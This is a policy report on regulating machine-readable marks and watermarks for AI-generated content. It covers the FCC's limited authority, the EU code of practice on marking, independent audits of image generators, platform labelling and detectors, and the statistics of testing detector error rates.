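An executive order cannot give an agency powers that Congress has not granted, and this one applies only "consistent with applicable law". Roy (2025) reported in *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says* that Carr immediately said the FCC would open the proceeding. A few days later he told senators that the agency was "open-minded" about the result. At the same hearing Anna Gomez, the only Democratic commissioner, called the FCC's authority "very dubious", according to FedScoop's *Brendan Carr says FCC will be 'open-minded' on Trump order* (2025). She said the Communications Act does not deal with AI and that, without a federal framework, the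 FCC had nothing to use against state laws. The D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly in 2019, when it held that the FCC could not impose a blanket ban on state net neutrality laws after disclaiming its own power to regulate there.

### What the FCC did in 2026

The FCC's deadline was 90 days after the Commerce Department published its list of objectionable state laws, which was due by 11 March 2026. If Commerce had published the list on that day, the FCC would have had until 9 June.

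The FCC had probably not opened the proceeding by late November. Broadband Breakfast, a trade outlet that follows the agency, published *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) on 29 November. The article reviews the year's federal moves against state AI laws, including the executive order, a White House framework for legislation in March and a draft Federal Trade Commission policy statement in July, but mentions no FCC proceeding. It also describes a House bill that would bar new state requirements for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. None of these requirements concerns marking content, and one of the bill's sponsors now wants to let more protective state laws stand.

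The FCC did act on one request about AI voices, which sought looser rules. In September its *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) invited views on a petition from the Club for Growth, a conservative group, to let callers use artificial voices, including AI ones, for non-commercial political calls to mobile phones without consent. Callers could make three calls in 30 days and would have ten days to honour a request to stop. Rouzer (2026) objects in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, written for the National Consumer Law Center, that the limit means little because so many campaigns and committees could each make three calls. The conditions Rouzer describes do not include marking the voice as AI-generated.

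David McIntosh, president of the Club for Growth, argued that the Constitution protects a conversation with a voter at least as much as a message about a parcel, which callers can already send this way. The group also said the change would help campaigns reach people in more languages and improve polling. Gomez predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation", according to the Associated Press report *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (ABC News, 2026). The FCC took comments until 5 October and replies until 19 October, two weeks before the midterm elections.

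### Supreme Court limits on what agencies may decide

For forty years, courts generally accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still consider the agency's view. Congress can still expressly leave a choice to the agency, but the court decides how far that choice extends.

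In January 2025 a federal appeals court relied on *Loper Bright* to strike down the FCC's net neutrality rules, holding that broadband is an "information service" and so is not covered by the rules for telephone companies. If those rules do not cover broadband, they are even harder to apply to an image generator that people reach through it. The same month another appeals court struck down an FCC rule that would have made telemarketers get separate consent for each seller, finding that the agency had gone beyond the TCPA. A rule requiring separate consent for AI calls, which the FCC had asked about in 2024, would be open to the same challenge.

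The FCC's 2024 ruling on AI voices is also open to challenge in court. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial courts hearing private lawsuits do not have to follow the FCC's reading of the TCPA. Courts will probably still agree with the ruling, because a cloned voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word.

*Loper Bright* leaves agencies more room on technical facts than on the meaning of statutes. Courts still review an agency's findings and policy choices with some deference, so a judge would not normally choose between two studies of watermark robustness. The technical judgments of the FCC's engineers could therefore matter a great deal in court, but only after the agency had shown that Congress gave it authority over the subject.

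*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned the fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for rural areas, poorer households, schools and libraries. Carriers pay for it, and a private non-profit company estimates each quarter how much it will need. The challengers argued that Congress had handed its taxing power to the FCC with too little guidance, and that the FCC had then handed it to the company. The Court rejected both arguments, 6–3. It found that Congress had given enough guidance by describing which services to support and limiting collections to what was sufficient to support them. The company only advised, while the FCC appointed its board, approved its budget, could revise its estimates and heard appeals from its decisions.

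A provenance rule could use a private body on similar terms. C2PA might maintain the list of trusted signers if the FCC approved changes to the list, heard appeals from companies that C2PA refused, and could overrule its decisions. But the FCC does not choose C2PA's steering committee. The easiest solution would be for the FCC to adopt one fixed edition of C2PA's specification, as it did for digital television, and accept the delay in updating it.

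### Whether authority or expertise has been the tighter limit

For images, video and AI models, the FCC has been limited more by its legal authority than by its lack of a watermark test, which it never got far enough to need. The 2005 broadcast flag judgment had already kept it from controlling what devices do with a programme after they receive it, and *Loper Bright* makes it riskier to read the old statutes broadly.

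The FCC had explicit power to set technical standards for telephone calls but proposed only a disclosure notice. A lack of expertise may have been the reason, since the agency asked whether it had enough and its engineers mostly work on radio. However, it could have commissioned a modest trial that sent human and AI voices through several telephone networks and measured how often each detector was right. It published no such trial with the proposal, so its ability to judge voice detectors remains untested.

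The political change of 2025 probably did more than either limit to stop the two disclosure proposals. No court struck them down and no laboratory found them unworkable. Carr, who had opposed the advertising rule as a commissioner, became chairman, and the agency turned from requiring disclosure to removing state laws. His two positions are not strictly contradictory, because he opposed new federal duties and would remove state ones. But a national disclosure standard for AI models would need a much broader legal basis than a required notice on stations the FCC already licenses.

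## The EU code of practice on marking AI-generated content

EU law explicitly requires AI-generated content to be marked, whereas the FCC has no such requirement. Under Article 50(2) of the AI Act, companies that provide AI systems generating audio, images, video or text must ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their technical solutions must also be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

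The Act does not define the four criteria. Roughly, a solution is effective if it helps people recognise AI content, interoperable if other companies' systems can work with it, robust if the mark survives alteration, and reliable if the detector is rarely wrong. The criteria can conflict, because sharing a detector widely helps interoperability but also helps attackers.

The duty to mark AI-generated content took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Content that was public before August needs no mark, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). A company that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, the trade news site PPC Land (2026) reported.

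Organisations that use AI have a separate duty under Article 50(4) to label deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest. The EU's code of practice has a section on each duty, and nearly all the technical requirements are in the section for providers.

### Who drafted the code

The AI Act asks the Commission's AI Office to facilitate codes of practice on marking and labelling. The office started the process in September 2025 and appointed six independent experts to lead the drafting. Three computer scientists, Kalina Bontcheva, Dino Pedreschi and Christian Riess, led the provider section.

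The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, lists more than 187 participants. In *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the experts Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2025) instead counted 187 written submissions to a public consultation and wrote of "hundreds of participants" overall, including AI companies, developers of marking techniques, large platforms, academics and civil society groups.

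The experts published a first draft in December 2025 and a second in March 2026, and consulted participants in three rounds. The European Commission published the final code on 10 June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026), which left companies less than eight weeks before the duty took effect. Its guidelines on the legal scope of Article 50 came out on 20 July, 13 days before that date.

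The process took about nine months, compared with eight years for the American digital television standard. The Commission's account lists consultations, workshops and commissioned studies, but no laboratory tests of competing marks. The experts wrote in December that they had had "insufficient time" for detailed proposals on every issue.

Signing the code is voluntary but carries a legal advantage. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for demonstrating compliance, so signatories can rely on it throughout the EU. According to the European Commission, a company that does not sign must show that its own measures are adequate, and the market surveillance authorities of different countries will assess them individually. It may also have to compare its measures with the code's and answer more requests for information. The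 code is therefore likely to become the standard of comparison even for companies that do not sign it.

Under the code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so an authority could still find that a signatory had broken the law. Companies must accept a section as a whole. Within a section, "will" introduces a mandatory measure, while "encouraged" and "may" introduce voluntary ones. Much of the argument over the drafts was about which of these words to use.

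### Two layers of marking

The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, is based on the view that in most cases no single technique meets all four criteria. Signatories must therefore put two marks on audio, images, video and "containerised" text (text in a file such as a PDF).

The first mark is metadata recording whether AI generated or altered the content. The company digitally signs and timestamps this metadata. The code only encourages naming the AI system and the company that provides it. The second mark is an imperceptible watermark.

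Plain text, such as a chatbot's answer, cannot carry metadata, so the code requires only a watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) needs no mark. The experts chose this threshold, which they expect to fall, because current techniques can watermark texts of that length with at least basic reliability. Many emails, product reviews and social media posts are shorter, so an automated campaign of short fake reviews could comply with the code without marking any of them.

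Under the code, a single mark is also enough for output that cannot leave a closed product and is mainly instructive. Spoken directions from a navigation device would probably qualify.

Signatories must make their best efforts to keep existing metadata when a user gives their system a marked file to edit. They must also forbid users to remove metadata marks, and may not sell or advertise tools for stripping marks. However, the code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata, so a social network that discards it on upload breaks no commitment. Identifying AI-generated content online therefore depends mostly on the watermark.

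### Free detectors and the February 2027 deadline

Each signatory must provide a detector for every marking technique it uses, so that the public can read the marks. It can release software, run an online service, or publish a specification that lets others build a detector. Detection must be free, except that a company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee to people who make very large numbers of requests, if its detector is expensive to run. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups always get free and unlimited use.

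These terms partly settle who gets a watermark's detection key. A company may keep the key secret and run the detector on its own servers, as long as anyone who might see the content can submit a file. An inspector can check the detector's answers by submitting files of known origin. If the detector requires an upload, the company must delete the file immediately after the check, which protects, for example, a journalist with a sensitive recording.

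Because text watermarks are less dependable, companies may restrict their text detectors to verified experts until better methods become standard. A teacher or employer who wants to check a suspicious letter may therefore have no access, although schools and universities can claim access as educational institutions.

Somebody who finds a picture online usually does not know which company's detector to ask. By 2 February 2027 signatories must adopt at least one way of solving this problem:

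- A standard method lets a checking tool send a file to the relevant companies' detectors and understand their answers.
- A signpost, which is a publicly readable mark in the content, tells the checking tool which detector to use.
- A consortium runs a shared detector that any other signatory can join.
- Another solution achieves comparable results.

The flexibility suits companies with different technologies, but it could defeat the purpose. If a third of the signatories chose signposts, another third a shared detector and the rest a common query method, a newsroom would need a tool that supported all three. The stricter *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) would have required a public watermark in all audio, images and video, and a shared repository of information on how to read the marks. Bontcheva and colleagues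 accepted that such a watermark offers no security, since its purpose is to direct people to the right detector.

### Criteria without thresholds

Commitment 3 of the code expands the four criteria into measures. It sets no minimum detection rate, maximum false positive rate or required level of robustness. The only important numbers in the provider section are the 200 tokens, the million users, the two marks and the dates.

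The experts chose not to set a number for effectiveness. A solution is effective if people can access and understand the detection results, and companies may test this on a panel of users. That is sensible because the criterion concerns human understanding.

For reliability, companies must measure how accurately the detector works on unaltered content, and how accuracy changes with the content's length, size, diversity and meaning. They must then demonstrate "low error rates". A company could describe a detector as having a low error rate whether it wrongly flagged one in 1,000 human-made pictures or one in a million. If a platform checked 100 million such pictures a day, the first rate would produce 100,000 false alarms daily and the second would produce 100.

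The term "error rate" is unclear. The code's glossary relates it to the probability of wrongly classifying content as AI-generated, which seems to mean the false positive rate, but then treats the false positive rate as one component of it. If the error rate is only the false positive rate, a detector that never flagged anything would have a perfect score. If it covers all errors, the result depends on the mix of samples. For example, in a test of 9,900 marked pictures and 100 unmarked ones, a detector that flagged every picture would be wrong only 1 per cent of the time. The drafts avoided this problem by asking for false positive and false negative rates separately.

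The robustness measure is more specific. Marks must withstand three kinds of ordinary processing:

- Changes in place, such as compression, added noise, screenshots or swapped words.
- Changes of position, such as cropping, rotation, altered pitch, paraphrasing or translation into another language and back.
- A trip through the physical world, such as printing and scanning a picture or recording a loudspeaker.

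Companies must also assess how well the marks resist attempts to copy, remove or alter them. The code's list of tests is better than those in most laws, but unlike Fritz's proposed image tests, it does not specify settings. A company following the code could crop away 5 per cent of a picture or 75 per cent and report either result as robustness to cropping.

Companies must meet the requirements "holistically" across all their marks, rather than mark by mark. This makes sense because the metadata and the watermark are meant to compensate for each other, but it also allows a strong mark to hide a weak one. Suppose a company's watermark survives ordinary handling in 60 per cent of pictures, and its detector always recognises intact metadata. If half the test pictures keep their metadata, the combined detection rate is 80 per cent. If none do, it is 60 per cent. The company chooses the test pictures,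 and pictures on social networks are often closer to the second case.

### Internal testing until benchmarks exist

Under Commitment 4, signatories must document how they comply, test their marks before a system goes on the market and regularly afterwards, train staff, and fix substantiated problems. They must also give a market surveillance authority their documentation and access to their marking and detection tools if it makes a reasoned request and needs these for its work.

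The code contains no common test. Until recognised evaluation methods and benchmarks emerge, companies test against "internal benchmarks and industry best practices". They may demonstrate compliance through documented internal testing, subject to review by the authorities. Using independent experts is optional. The AI Office can endorse a benchmark after consulting the AI Board and a task force of signatories.

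The EU code gives companies more control than American manufacturers of radio equipment have, because the FCC sets both the limit and the test method for that equipment. Under the code, the company chooses the method, runs the test and judges whether the result is good enough, and then an authority looks at the documents.

An authority would find these documents hard to assess. Company A might report that its detector finds 97 per cent of its pictures after light cropping, and company B that its detector finds 60 per cent after severe cropping, yet B's watermark could easily be the better one. Comparing all the signatories' reports would normally show the state of the art, but results from different private tests cannot be used to rank the watermarks. The authority would have to test both companies' pictures itself, using the same alterations. The code gives it the access to do this, including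 unlimited free use of the detectors. National authorities such as Germany's Bundesnetzagentur would also need enough staff to run the tests.

Leaving out thresholds was defensible. Researchers had not agreed on a test, so any number the experts fixed in June 2026 might have been arbitrary, and a low threshold could have discouraged companies from doing better. But the experts could still have prescribed common test conditions for images, such as the alterations that Fritz lists, and required companies to report the results without setting a pass mark. Authorities would then have had comparable figures from the first day, and the AI Office could have used them to set a threshold later.

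### What the commissioned study found, and the missing standards

Fritz finished the Commission's study of image and video marking in October 2025, a month before the experts' first workshops. The study found several techniques promising, but none was a complete solution in every context. Improving a technique on one criterion tends to make it worse on another, such as privacy, accessibility or expense. The code's combination of marks is a natural response to these limits.

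Fritz's criticisms of C2PA's signed metadata are more detailed, and the code addresses only some of them. This metadata often exceeds 10 kilobytes and can be larger than the picture it describes, which gives websites a reason to delete it. The code's minimum content is much smaller, although the signature and certificate still take up space. Checking metadata stored on a company's server can show that company who is examining which file, a problem the code's data protection rules partly address. But Fritz also found that the C2PA specification allows a signature to count as valid after its certificate has expired or been revoked. The provider section has no rule on what a detector should report in that case, which is what went wrong with the Nikon camera.

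Formal standards could fill many of these gaps. In most EU product law, European standards bodies write the technical detail, and a company that follows their standards is presumed to comply. Article 50(2) refers to "relevant technical standards", but the experts wrote that interoperability standards existed only for signed metadata and that European and international bodies would need to do further work.

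C2PA has taken its specification for signed metadata to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) as draft 22144. Under the code, companies are to adopt "relevant established standards or best practices" for metadata, but this measure names neither C2PA nor ISO. C2PA can therefore change what companies do in practice by revising its specification, without any decision by the AI Office.

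### What changed between the drafts

The first draft was considerably more demanding than the final code.

| Subject | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark built into open-weight models | Mandatory | Absent | Absent |
| Record of each editing step | Mandatory | Optional | Optional |
| Detectors that work without a mark | Mandatory for model providers | Optional | Optional |
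| Signed certificate of origin for plain text | Mandatory | Encouraged | Absent |
| Button for adding a visible label | Mandatory, on by default | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Measures of accuracy | False positives and false negatives | The same, plus the success rate of attacks | "Error rate" |
| Proof for an alternative technique | No specific test | Independently verified benchmarks | Recognised benchmarks, with internal tests in the meantime |
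| Access for authorities | All relevant information and the system | The same, including "legal-grade" detectors | Compliance documents and marking tools, where necessary |

The change on open-weight models matters most for deliberate deception. Anyone can download such a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and run it on a private computer. If separate software adds the watermark, the user can delete that step. The first draft would have required companies to train the watermark into the weights, which is harder to undo. According to its glossary, this protection is limited because the watermarking key is in effect part of the download. The final code only encourages model providers to add watermarks at the model level.

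Some revisions made the code stronger or clearer. The 200-token threshold replaced an undefined exemption for very short text. The final version added printing, scanning and re-recording to the robustness list, prohibited the marketing of tools that strip marks, and required any replacement detector to recognise older content.

### Who wanted the changes

The experts said in March that they had made parts of the first draft voluntary where these went beyond the AI Act. That explanation fits several of the changes. Article 50(2) requires companies to mark output, and it is hard to read it as also requiring them to record what human editors did. The explanation fits the changes to testing less well, because the Act clearly requires marks to be robust and reliable. Asking for separate false positive rates or independent verification would have interpreted that duty without extending it. In their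 introduction to the second draft, the experts thank hundreds of participants but do not say who asked for which change.

WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, urged the experts not to drop the watermark requirement for open-weight models "in response to open-source community pushback". According to WITNESS, the objections mainly concerned technical feasibility and the limits of marking weights. It accepted that these were legitimate but wanted the experts to address them in guidance. It proposed that the original developers build in the mark, that people who adapt a model preserve it where feasible, and that websites hosting models share the work. WITNESS warned that without the requirement, people who spread disinformation could use open models with "zero friction".

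WITNESS asked for three other main changes to the provider section, and the final code shows how far civil society got:

- It wanted metadata to exclude personal information by default. The final text moves towards this by discouraging privacy-sensitive information in the metadata and suggesting a separate place for it.
- It wanted a mandatory record of the tools and operations behind a piece of content, with information about people left out. The record stayed optional.
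- It wanted companies to publish summaries of their test results. The final code requires documentation only for the authorities.

The last refusal makes the problem of internal testing worse. Independent researchers can use the detectors, but they cannot see what companies tested or how they decided the results were good enough. A short public summary would have been a small burden on companies and would have made selective testing much riskier.

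Google and Meta both signed the code in late July while criticizing it. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, warned that more regulatory complexity could hurt European competitiveness while the technology is still developing, and that overlapping labels could confuse people. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, made almost the same points. Both statements came weeks after the experts had finished, so they show the companies' remaining objections but not any concessions they had already obtained. Meta had refused to sign the EU's separate code for general-purpose AI models a year earlier, so its signature suggests it found this one tolerable.

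Google also has a commercial interest in how companies meet the interoperability deadline. Massin reported that Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI were working with Google to adopt its watermarking technology, SynthID. A watermark shared by that many companies would make checking much easier. It could also give Google the kind of control over access that Stigler warned about, unless the shared detector stays open to smaller competitors on fair terms. The code requires a consortium's detector to be open in this way, but it does not regulate a company's terms for licensing its watermark.

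The record does not establish capture by Carpenter and Moss's test. The requirements clearly moved in the industry's favour, but the experts gave a legal reason for many of the changes, and some had good technical grounds. For example, the final code states that detectors that work without a mark were not yet mature enough to meet the Act's criteria, which agrees with Fritz's account of their weaknesses. The experts also kept the two marks, the text watermark and the free detectors, all of which cost companies money. Capture is most plausible as an explanation for the weaker testing rules, which the Act's scope does little to explain.

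### Signatories and task forces

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, roughly half of them small and recent companies. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the provider section and 219 the labelling section, and some had signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, and Synthesia, which makes AI video.

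Adobe, Amazon, ElevenLabs, Midjourney, Stability AI and xAI were not on the November list of provider signatories. Not signing is legal, and these companies may still comply in other ways. But an authority would have to examine each of their solutions separately, which takes more technical work than checking a signatory against the code. The code may therefore help authorities least with the companies that need the closest scrutiny.

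The Commission planned to launch two task forces of signatories in September 2026 to share good practice, report on how the measures work and advance the technology. The AI Office is also to consult the provider task force before endorsing a benchmark. The companies should be included because they know which tests are realistic, but they also know which tests their own marks would fail and could argue against those. The AI Office could reduce that risk by publishing the proposed tests together with the companies' objections, and by having a laboratory with no stake in any watermark run the tests first.

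The AI Office will review the code at least every two years and can update it sooner. The code's general wording helps between reviews, since companies have to keep up with the state of the art. But without a shared benchmark, an authority that thinks a company has fallen behind would first have to prove what the state of the art is.

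## Independent tests of how AI systems mark their output

Companies that follow the EU code test their own marks and keep the results for the authorities. Most public evidence on how marking works in practice therefore comes from university researchers and journalists, who have needed only ordinary customer accounts and mostly free software.

### Fifty image generators

In *Missing the Mark*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2026) of Maastricht University checked 50 widely used image generators for machine-readable marks and visible labels. They first posted the study in March 2025, more than 16 months before the EU's marking duty took effect, so it measures early practice rather than compliance with it.

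The researchers chose 50 image generators to cover each way that companies offer them to the public. Ten run on the company's own model, as ChatGPT does, and the researchers found these through Google Search. Another 30 came from the top 15 results on Google Search and the top 15 on Apple's App Store. Half of these 30 disclose that they use another company's model, and half sell a model under their own name without disclosing whose it is. The last ten run on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

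The researchers made at least two pictures with each generator on its standard settings, using the prompt "A PhD student" and a request for a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a generator refused the Trump prompt, they asked for a fake photograph of the river Maas flooding Maastricht. They read each company's documentation and any available source code, and ran the pictures through a metadata reader, C2PA's checking tool and the only two watermark detectors they could find. They published the combined checking software for anyone to use.

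Nineteen of the 50 generators (38 per cent) added a machine-readable mark to their output. Eight of the ten companies with their own models used one, compared with 11 of the other 40. Metadata was the most common method, used by 12 generators. Eight used a watermark, including Google's Gemini, which used both. Nine generators (18 per cent) put a visible label on the deepfake, and all nine put the same label on harmless pictures. An earlier version of the study gave 8 per cent because it counted only the four generators that did not let users opt out of the label or pay to avoid it.

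Rijsbosch and colleagues describe the marking by the 38 per cent as "adequate", which is generous. They included five generators even though they found marks in only some of those generators' pictures. Without those five, the share falls to 28 per cent. Six more relied only on plain metadata, which anyone can delete, and excluding them too would leave eight generators, or 16 per cent. The researchers recorded whether a mark was present but did not test whether it survived editing.

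Other limits could have made the figure too low. The researchers could not find a watermark if its owner kept the detector private, as Meta did at the time. Some generators had no download button, and saving the picture another way may have removed its metadata. Two pictures per generator can show that a mark exists but give little evidence of how often it is missing. The study also covered no audio, video or text.

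Only two of the ten generators on Hugging Face marked their pictures, although the developers of the underlying models often did so in their own products. An inspector who tests only the developer's own app would therefore miss the unmarked pictures from generators on Hugging Face. Of the 40 generators outside Hugging Face, only three came from companies listed in an EU country, so a European authority would mostly deal with foreign firms.

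### From the generator to the social network

A mark helps the public only if the platform that receives the file reads it or at least leaves it in place. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested this in autumn 2025 by publishing 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on five platforms. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools. The companies that replied did not dispute the results and described labelling as a work in progress.

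Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. It found that whether a file got a label depended on the tool, the platform and the device used for the upload. Auditors who upload every file from one device would miss the differences between devices.

In September 2026 a group that included all three Maastricht researchers ran a smaller test with more AI tools (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026, *Drowning in AI Slop*). They made 17 photorealistic images and videos with ten tools, confirmed which marks each file carried, and uploaded them to four platforms from empty accounts. A day later the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61 per cent. Two of the files had only a visible watermark. Without those files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65 per cent, so missing machine-readable marks do not explain most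 of the failures.

| Platform | Share labelled, Indicator, March 2026 | Share labelled, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% |
| X | Not tested | 41% |
| YouTube | About half | 63% |

The two tests used different files, so the columns are not strictly comparable, but Instagram's change is probably real. It labelled 15 of 105 images in March and all five files from the same three companies' tools in September. X labelled both OpenAI files, but TikTok labelled neither, although both files carried signed metadata and a watermark.

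The researchers also downloaded the files again where the platform allowed it. Most of the original marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could read. TikTok consistently added signed metadata to the files it had labelled, but the other platforms mostly did not. From January 2027, California will forbid large platforms from stripping provenance data that follows a recognised standard, according to Katz (2026), in *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label. Cameras Are Next*. Katz works for a company that sells provenance technology, but an inspector can easily test compliance by uploading a marked file, downloading it and comparing the two.

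Auditing posts that other people have made is much harder. The same researchers collected 10,722 posts and examined 500 of them by hand, using the European Commission's definition of a deepfake. Of the 43 deepfakes they found by searching for subjects such as war, floods and Trump, only 14 (33 per cent) carried a platform's label. If those 43 were a random sample, the true share of labelled deepfakes could be between about 20 and 48 per cent.

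The count of 43 may also miss the most convincing fakes, because the researchers classified a post as AI-made only when they saw clear signs of it. The platforms had put AI labels on five posts in which the researchers found no clear signs, even after a long look. EU law requires platforms to give researchers access to data, but the platforms leave AI labels out of it, so the researchers collected the posts by scraping the sites.

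### The companies' own detectors

Since 2 August 2026 California has required AI companies with more than a million monthly users to offer the public a free detector. Indicator and WITNESS checked 13 companies that appeared to be large enough, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney and ElevenLabs. The testers found no dedicated public detector at seven of them. Among the other six, only one company had a detector that recognised every image from its own generator. The testers estimated company size from web traffic, so some firms might dispute that the law covers them, but an inspector can find out in a few minutes whether a company has a detector.

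Reuters had tested Meta's detector in July, when it was still a preview. According to the Reuters report on GDN Online, the detector recognised all 40 images that the reporters had made with Meta's new generator, but missed 55 per cent of them after one ordinary edit, a weakness large enough to show up in a sample of 40.

The detectors are also awkward to use on many files. A summer 2026 guide for journalists from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) found that OpenAI's public tool could not check video, that Meta's tool accepted videos only up to 50 megabytes, and that most people used Google's by asking the Gemini chatbot about a file. Such detectors recognise only marks from the company's own tools.

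Text is further behind. According to CEPA, a think tank on European policy, Anthropic and Google watermark their models' text and OpenAI is testing a method. On the day the EU's grace period ended, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that large companies were still struggling to let people check whether text came from their tools. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist formerly at OpenAI, was "disappointed" that the public had no effective detectors.

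Using many separate detectors also raises the chance of a false alarm. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies that run the same open model and mark its output with different keys. Anyone checking a post would have to ask all hundred. If each detector wrongly flags one unmarked item in 1,000 and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a genuine photograph is about 9.5 per cent. Auditors who test each detector separately could therefore approve all of them even though together they wrongly flag genuine items far too often.

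### How many checks an audit needs

The numbers in the following examples are illustrative, and no regulator has adopted them. They show how the size of an audit depends on the promise being checked.

If a rule requires a false positive rate below 1 per cent, an inspector can run the detector on unmarked items of known origin and count the wrong flags. A detector with a true rate of exactly 1 per cent would get *n* items in a row right with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5 per cent at *n* = 299. So 299 clean results in a row are enough to reject a rate of 1 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence. For a limit of 0.1 per cent, the inspector would need 2,995 clean results.

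The inspector also has to know whether the detector stays accurate after files have been altered. Testing 20 kinds of alteration on four content types (text, images, audio and video) makes 80 combinations. The 1 per cent standard takes 299 checks per combination, or 23,920 per system, and the 0.1 per cent standard takes 239,600 per system.

Software running one check a second could finish the 23,920 checks in under seven hours, while a person uploading files by hand at one a minute would need about ten working weeks. Measuring the detection rate on marked files requires a separate sample, but an inspector can generate as many of those files as needed.

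A test that allows no errors is also very strict. A detector with a true false positive rate of 0.5 per cent meets the 1 per cent limit, but it would get through 299 items without an error only about 22 per cent of the time. Even a detector that wrongly flags one item in 10,000 would have only about a 9 per cent chance of making no errors across all 80 combinations. A workable test has to allow some errors and use more items. For example, 473 items with no more than one wrong flag support the same conclusion as 299 with none. The inspector must choose between these designs before seeing any results, because adding items after a failure until the detector passes would invalidate the 95 per cent confidence level.

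### Wrong flags in a million images

A low false positive rate can still produce many false accusations when most content is genuine. If 100,000 of a million images are AI-made, a detector that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will flag 90,000 AI images and 9,000 genuine ones. About one in 11 of its flags will be wrong.

The result depends heavily on how common AI images are. If they made up only 1 per cent of the million, the same detector would produce 9,000 correct flags and 9,900 wrong ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1 per cent would reduce the wrong flags to 990. A regulator therefore can't set a sensible limit on false positives without estimating the share of AI content where the detector will be used, and that share differs between a newspaper's photo desk and a site for AI art.

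*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of social media platforms' policies, found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let users appeal when the platform mislabels human-made content as AI-generated.

### Where the difficulty lies

The first difficulty in designing a test is deciding what counts as an error. According to Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, Anthropic's watermark also appears in text that its model Claude has only proofread, which the AI Act exempts from marking. If Claude corrects the commas in an essay a student wrote, a detector that flags the essay has correctly found the watermark but has flagged human writing. Two laboratories could run the same detector on the same texts and report very different false positive rates, depending on whether they count flagged proofread texts as errors.

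The inspector also needs unmarked material whose origin is certain. Photographs taken before AI image generators existed meet this requirement, but they don't resemble those from a new phone, which may use AI to sharpen a face or remove noise. Recent pictures from the internet are unsuitable if trained researchers can't tell which are AI-made. A regulator would probably have to commission its own collection of photographs, recordings and texts, in several languages, and keep part of it secret so that companies could not tune their detectors to it.

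Access to private detectors is more a legal and practical matter than a scientific one. An inspector needs permission to submit tens of thousands of files automatically, with no limit on size or number, and needs a score for each file as well as a yes or no. The scores show how close the detector came to a wrong answer and whether the company has set its threshold sensibly. Even with the unlimited use that the EU code promises, an inspector should send some files through an ordinary account and compare the answers, in case the company treats official accounts differently.

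Outsiders can avoid the problem if the watermarking method is public. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) describes a test of Google's text watermark on one of Google's downloadable models. The test used open-source software and needed no help from the company. Such a test can't show whether Google's commercial products use the same settings.

The choice of alterations is the hardest of these matters to settle because it largely determines which companies pass. The same paper found no standard protocol for such tests in any medium. Each of the 20 alterations in the example above would need a strength, and testing three strengths instead of one would raise the total from 23,920 checks to 71,760. The extra computing would cost little. But somebody has to decide whether a severe edit that few users make should count as much as the light compression that affects nearly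 every upload, and companies will disagree depending on which of the two their marks fail.

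## Germany's network regulator as enforcer of the EU rules

In the EU, national market surveillance authorities have the legal duty to check AI marks, though university researchers and journalists have run most of the public tests. Germany gave most of this work to its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The agency already polices the market for radio equipment, so it knows how to buy a product, test it and order a seller to fix or withdraw it.

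The AI Act required every member state to name its authorities by 2 August 2025, but Germany was almost a year late. The government sent its bill to parliament only in March 2026. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) contains the bill's text, the government's reasons for it and a detailed cost estimate. The law took effect on 29 July 2026, according to the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), four days before the duty to mark AI content did.

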